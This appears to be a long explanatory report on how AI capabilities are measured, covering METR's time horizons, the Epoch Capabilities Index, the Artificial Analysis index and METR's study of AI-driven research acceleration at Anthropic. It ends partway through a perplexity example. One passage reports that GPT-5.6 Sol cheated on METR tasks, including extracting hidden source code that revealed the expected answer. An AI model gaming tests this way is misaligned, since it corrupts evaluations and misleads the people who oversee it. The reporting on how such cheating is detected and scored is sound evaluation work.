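Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared it with other kinds of work, using data up to March 2025. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

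The ratio is imprecise because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main test of visual computer use, and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Some of the difference was due more to clumsiness than to poor judgement. OSWorld's creators had found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. A METR researcher repeated the 40-to-100 range in January 2026, but it came from the same measurements.

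Models can now complete most of the short tasks. When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12% of its tasks and people completed 72%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best models scored over 85% on a corrected version. A successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best system fully completed 20.6% of them. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar gap for a single model, which scored 79.5% on the corrected OSWorld and 13.9% on OSWorld 2.0.

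These results allow a rough update of METR's ratio. METR assumed that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, a system that completes 20.6% of tasks lasting 1.6 hours would complete half of those lasting about 20 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, which is 36 times as long. The gap may therefore still have been near the lower end of METR's range in mid-2026, although this calculation treats every task as if it had the median length, and the software estimate was very uncertain.

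A time horizon may also not be the right measure here. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that tasks that take people longer also took AI agents more steps, but that human time predicted the agents' success less well than it does for software tasks. A short task can be hard because it requires precise perception or quick interaction.

Many tests of computer use are still short. The tasks in *OS-Omni* (November 2026) cover five operating systems but take people only about 200 seconds on average. Agents struggle with unfamiliar programs. In *OSExpert* (March 2026), they succeeded on at most 10% of tasks with interfaces they had not seen before. Across the whole test, they took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts.

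### Long jobs, learning and physical work

Most long benchmark tasks, unlike most long jobs, don't involve other people, and none of METR's tasks requires a conversation with a person. If a model had a time horizon of three years, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it compared hardly test the main skills of either.

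Experiments in real settings fill a small part of this gap. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute based on expert interviews, cites a trial in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine. The model did not make a profit. The report's evidence dates from about 2025, and parts of it are out of date. Most of the experts considered AI's inability to produce original scientific insights a major shortcoming, but models have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics.

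Few tests specifically measure learning during a task. Epoch AI built one, EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a long strategic board game. Models play reasonably well from the start but have shown little or no improvement with practice. Such learning matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a test before release can't establish the most a model could do if it keeps learning afterwards.

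*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the related problem of memory. Many systems store information outside the model and retrieve it later. They can retrieve a new fact but still fail to revise conclusions that depend on it. The review did not test any models, so it is better evidence of which problems concern researchers than of how the newest models perform.

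Most of these schemes deliberately exclude physical work, including those from Fang and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and GDPval. That leaves the OECD's two ratings from 2024, both at level 2. The few other measurements suggest that AI is much weaker at physical work. According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Tesla's self-driving system was also improving, but its measure took about 20 months to double, compared with two to six months for software and reasoning tasks. Epoch AI suggests a test that falls between office work and robotics, in which a model talks an inexperienced technician through the repair of a factory machine.

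### Work that is hard to grade

Automatic grading helps explain why benchmark coverage and models' abilities are both uneven. If a program can check an answer, evaluators can easily build a benchmark, and developers can use the same kind of task for training. Models therefore tend to be strongest on the work that benchmarks cover best. METR warns that this overlap between benchmarks and training makes it hard to design an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work.

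Human grading avoids some of this problem but is slow and not very consistent. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71% of the time on GDPval's public tasks. An automated grader agreed with the experts nearly as often, 66% of the time, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. To score one model, the researchers collected 1,980 comparisons, nine on each of 220 tasks. At more than an hour each, these would take one expert about a year of full-time work.

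## How are results from different tests put on one scale?

A score of 60% on an old benchmark may show less ability than 10% on a new one, and few models have taken the same set of tests. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of the models that took it, and places models and benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis gives every model the same nine tests and averages the results. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. All three methods describe a model with a single number, which works only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others.

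### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI applies the standard psychometric formula for success on a single task to a whole benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

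Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below that difficulty. Its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(0.08 × 5.4)), or 39%, on WeirdML and 1/(1 + e^(0.21 × 5.4)), or 24%, on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty, and the same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

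| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 24% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

Epoch AI's own figure for ARC-AGI at 140 is 25%, presumably because it uses an unrounded slope.

A steep benchmark separates models well when their ability is near its difficulty and poorly otherwise. Two models with ECIs of 165 and 175 would score 98% and almost 100% on ARC-AGI, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. On WeirdML, which is less steep, they would score 83% and 91%.

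### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, which is possible because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose model A scores 27% on an old test and model B scores 73%. On a newer test, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, a score of 27% puts a model 10 points below a test's difficulty and 73% puts it 10 points above. B is therefore 20 points above A, and C is 20 points above B, so C is 40 points above A even though they never took the same test. The newer test is also 20 points harder than the old one.

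This example assumes the slopes, which can't be worked out from B's results alone. Finding which test is steeper requires at least two models that have taken both tests. If the log-odds gap between two models is twice as large on one test as on the other, the first test has twice the slope.

Even perfect data would not determine the scale. Expected scores stay the same if 50 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI settles this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI of 150 does not mean a model is 15% better than one at 130. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the index, instead set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, at zero. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

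Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They found the ability and difficulty values that best fit those scores. The current index instead uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty. The published ECI is the average of that range, and Epoch AI also gives an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them.

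Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little because they fall on the flat ends of the curve, where even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as the one for guessing. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, evaluators can tell that it is difficult but can't estimate its difficulty well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests.

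The fit uses one average score per benchmark, so a test with a few dozen questions counts as one data point, the same as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 16,000. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new answers. Using results for individual questions would solve this, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

### Reading an ECI value

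Epoch AI advises readers to compare ECI values with each other and not to interpret any value by itself. A model's ECI can change even if that model isn't retested, because each new result for other models slightly alters the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks. A specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still have a low ECI.

To make ECI points easier to interpret, Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons. A straight-line fit between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation between models. Using a single benchmark instead of the ability estimates typically accounted for about 62%, although GPQA Diamond accounted for 75%. When Epoch AI launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly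 one doubling of the time horizon.

A high ECI does not show that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so anyone can recalculate it from a model's test results. Version 5 came out on 28 October 2026. Its four categories, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, each count for 25%. Artificial Analysis divides them among nine tests:

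| Category | Private or held-out tests | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | CritPt (10%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%) | HLE-Diamond (10%) |
| **Total** | **60%** | **40%** |

"Held-out" includes tests such as CritPt, a set of physics research problems, where only the answers are secret.

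The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The total doesn't show how much better the model scores on knowledge work than on science, which matters to someone choosing a model for either.

AA-Briefcase results need an extra conversion because they are Elo ratings from comparisons between models, and Elo ratings have no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is fixed at 1,000, therefore scores 25%. A gain of 100 Elo points adds five percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the index on the day a model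 is added, even if the published rating later changes.

The publisher of this index sets the weights by judgment, whereas the ECI's statistical fit determines how much each benchmark counts. Version 4.3 gave 30% each to agents and general ability and 20% each to coding and science, according to a copy of the announcement in the newsletter The Code. Applying those weights to Mistral Large 4's scores, with knowledge work in place of agents, raises its total to 28.1.

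### What version 5 changed

The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. It had postponed changes to keep the index stable through several major launches, but decided that models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

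Version 5 raised the private share to 60% and widened the apparent gap between open-weight and closed models. Under version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5 it was 12 points behind, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 46, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights but had promised to do so by 4 November. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

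ITHome's explanation is that developers had tuned open models to public questions, and that private questions removed this advantage. This may be partly right, but some of the largest gaps are on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, also public, Kimi scored 34% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, 63%. However, Kimi came first on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. Version 5 changed task difficulty, subject mix and secrecy together, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

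The 3 and the 12 are also points on different scales. Harder tests can spread the same models further apart, just as a university exam can separate two good mathematicians who would score about the same on a school exam. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of 8 ECI points behind since January, but that figure can't be compared with the 3 or the 12. Epoch AI also expressed the gap as an average delay of four months, which is easier to compare across indices because a month is the same length in all of them.

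Effort settings also complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5's score varied by 23 points between low and maximum effort, almost twice its gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

Because scores from different versions aren't comparable, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. It places the main language models since November 2022 on a continuous scale. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, and ITHome reports that its design draws on the ECI. Artificial Analysis now ranks current models by an average and compares models from different years with a method like Epoch AI's.

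### METR's time horizon

METR's method measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to do it, instead of estimating the difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster took eight hours.

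Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR averages the times of the successful attempts with the geometric mean, which suits times that vary by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who failed might have needed much more time.

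The choice of which people to time matters even more. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

The researchers then record whether each model succeeds or fails at each task and fit this curve:

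probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR fixes it in advance and estimates only h and β for each model.

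METR stresses that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

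### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

METR's first published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so at 27 minutes β × ln(h/t) must equal ln 4. With h = 289 minutes:

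β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

For a one-hour task, β × ln(289/60) is 0.92, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.92)) is about 71%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.585, or 1.5. This curve is unusually flat. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times as long. At 80% success, the model was only about as good as older ones, so a company that needed reliable results would have seen little of the improvement in the 50% horizon.

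The curve also gives a horizon of about seven seconds for 99% success, but this estimate is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result.

Lewis found a stranger problem with the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. Changing all its failures on short tasks to passes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because a single curve has to fit all the tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis suspects that single-step tasks of under a minute separate strong models from weak ones less sharply than longer tasks do, and that one slope cannot describe both.

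### Time Horizon 1.1 and the 16-hour limit

In early 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. METR also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

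The changes substantially altered the estimates for some models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The new software doesn't explain that rise, since it produced an estimate of 270 minutes on the old tasks. The added long tasks also narrowed the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate, or over 21 hours, to 2.3 times. Lewis later used a figure of 293 minutes, which probably reflects METR's statistical correction of March 2026.

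METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable reflects how few of these tasks the best models fail. Suppose that all 31 of the long tasks took exactly eight hours, and that a model's 50% horizon was five times its 80% horizon, which is typical. With a time horizon of 32 hours, the model should pass about 24 of the 31 tasks, and with a time horizon of 64 hours, about 27. Doubling the horizon would add only about three passes, and a different choice of equally hard tasks could easily change the result by that much. Lee reports that when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is below the limit, METR researcher David Rein told readers that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

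Adding more long tasks would not solve the problem of how to score cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Scoring such a run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly.

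METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated set includes much longer tasks and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well above the 16-hour limit that applied to the tasks in version 1.1.

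### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

The ECI of the best models rises in roughly a straight line, while their time horizons curve sharply upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. Exponentiating a roughly steady rise in test performance gives the time horizon. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

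Differences between time horizons make more sense in doublings than in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If an hour were a fixed amount of ability, that 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the gain is much smaller than the progress that came before it. Going from the two-second time horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, to that of Opus 4.5 took 13 doublings, and going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took another 1.3.

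Lewis explains the curve by arguing that the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics might need an hour for an exam question that would take an amateur weeks with the textbooks, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Studies of people taking tests also find that completion times vary by multiples. If so, exponential growth in the time horizon is compatible with steady growth in ability.

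The ECI avoids this problem, but its equal steps also depend on an assumption. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The ECI uses a logistic curve, which means that moving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as moving from 88% to 95%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would give different distances between models. It is also doubtful that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, as the ECI assumes. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

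The order of models on the ECI is fairly secure. Lewis calculated a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their simple ranks, so replacing one with the other would barely change most charts. Claims that one release was a bigger step than another, or that progress has sped up, are much less secure. People write new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. If the changing set of tests distorts the ECI, it may distort the time horizon in a similar way, since METR also joined easier and harder sets of tasks. Agreement between the two measures would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

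### Why benchmark scores rise together

A single scale makes sense only if different tests rank models in similar ways, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared the rankings from pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

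Part of this agreement arises only because models have improved over time. If a comparison includes GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, almost any two tests will put them in the same order. Rankings can differ more when tests cover only recent models. The ECI's correlations with its own component benchmarks (median 0.90) are also weak support for the index, because it is made from those benchmarks.

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, can show what variation remains after the common trend. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, independent of the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum, or component, accounts for about half of the variation. The weights on its main benchmarks are all positive and fairly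 similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, as would be expected if it reflected a general ability.

The second component weights tests of agents and computer use positively, and tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath negatively. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component's size was only borderline significant, and the analysis had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern by another method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for Anthropic's current ones.

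Scores on different tests may rise together because one underlying ability drives them all, or because developers work on many separate skills that customers want. If there were only one ability, a company could only raise or lower it, and its models would not have a recognisable profile. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, which would make such profiles likely, and sees stronger evidence in the money that developers spend on specialised training data.

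A high ECI would be a good reason to expect competence at a task that no benchmark covers if the scores reflect one underlying ability, but a much weaker reason if they reflect many separately trained skills. A clean test would be to give models an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and check whether the scores follow the general trend. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

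Epoch AI has partly responded to the problem of specialised skills by publishing separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general one.

### Adding people to the scale

No single scale of test difficulty can be right for both people and many AI models. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do no better than guessing on the PhD-level questions in GPQA, while many models find GPQA easier than ARC-AGI.

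In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI to four abilities and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has four weights, one for how much it depends on each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, compares the sum with the benchmark's difficulty and converts the result into a score with the usual curve. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. The curve starts at the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options.

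| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a visual physics test | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
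| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Unknown, as nobody ran these tests on frontier models |

The researchers named the abilities after seeing which benchmarks grouped together, so "fluid intelligence" is a label for a group of puzzle tests. The lead in science should be read with similar caution. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but such questions mostly test wide recall, which is a small part of doing research.

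The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a one-ability version did. This is good evidence that the ECI discards real information, but weaker evidence for these four abilities in particular. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, an average of about six per test-taker, and at first the calculation gave different answers each time it ran. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before.

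Even then, six of ten runs agreed with the results in the table. In the other four, the best models were still below average adults in fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group in agentic capabilities. Both sets of results fit the scores equally well. Only a handful of measurements place humans on the agentic scale, so timing more people on long tasks would do more to settle the comparison than testing more models.

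## What can be known about models that have not been released?

Outside testers can usually try a model only once its developer releases it, so most catalogue entries begin around the release date. By then the developer may have been using the model for months. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models known to outsiders only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and it used unreleased models to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, including the unreleased ones. That same month, OpenAI published a measurement it had long used internally to track its models' training.

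### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

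METR had much wider access than a tester normally gets. According to extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included benchmark scores for internal models with sample tasks and graded answers, historical data on training efficiency, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive even for METR.

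METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the internal version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and public ECI values are not comparable. If Anthropic published an AECI score for Model 4, Epoch AI could not add it directly to its own chart.

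To look for a change of speed, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. With the change in October 2025, METR's ratio was 1.9. In other words, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Other choices gave other ratios:

| Estimate | New rate divided by old rate |
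|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The first two rows differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. There are so few models in total that a few can change the result. Anthropic had earlier fitted a slope of about 13.6 points a year to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the line. The newer internal models make it much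 harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. As thezvi notes, someone could argue this from public models alone.

The figure of 1.4 is the most serious challenge to the headline number. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and mean that it accelerated less than 1.9 suggests. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, in which case its real progress could have been as fast as its scores imply.

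A ratio of slopes also depends on a point on the index representing the same amount of progress at every level, which Lewis doubts for the public ECI. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes the distances between its newest models even less certain. METR's other evidence therefore matters, but it is harder for outsiders to judge.

### What caused the faster progress

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is substantially uncertain and believes other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR they used AI mainly as an assistant. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that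 it might do so soon.

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to run.

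METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if further automation speeds up research, or if real-world effects have grown faster than the index. The estimate could be too high if non-AI causes mattered more than METR thought, if the index gives too much weight to easily checked tasks, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the study agreed with the estimate of "about twice as fast."

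The study's measurements also miss some differences between models. In a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2's lead on the AECI, a general index, was only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal use without giving it many general skills. If so, a general index would underrate the kind of unreleased model that could do most to speed up research.

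### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR had therefore seen evidence for its conclusions beyond the index, but readers cannot tell how strong that evidence was.

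Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

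This reason is plausible for details of training methods. It is less convincing for summary numbers, from which a competitor could learn that progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Access to secret models also need not lead to such heavy redaction. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But that report examined whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, a subject that reveals less about how to train a better model.

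Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which had a public and a private version, lets outsiders see the effect of selective disclosure. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered exceeding two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement and METR's figure are both accurate, but they give readers very different impressions.

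In a separate review, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could find this discrepancy only because it had access to both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

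METR's study supports an entry in a public catalogue for a trend, but not for any particular model. The entry should give the range of 1.1 to 2.9 beside the headline figure of 1.9 and state that most of the supporting evidence is secret.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI's disclosure concerns perplexity, an older and simpler measurement. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text by assigning a probability to every possible token. Perplexity measures how much probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

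Suppose that a model reads four tokens of a computer program:

| Position | Probability given to the token that came next | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| **Average** | | **0.831** |

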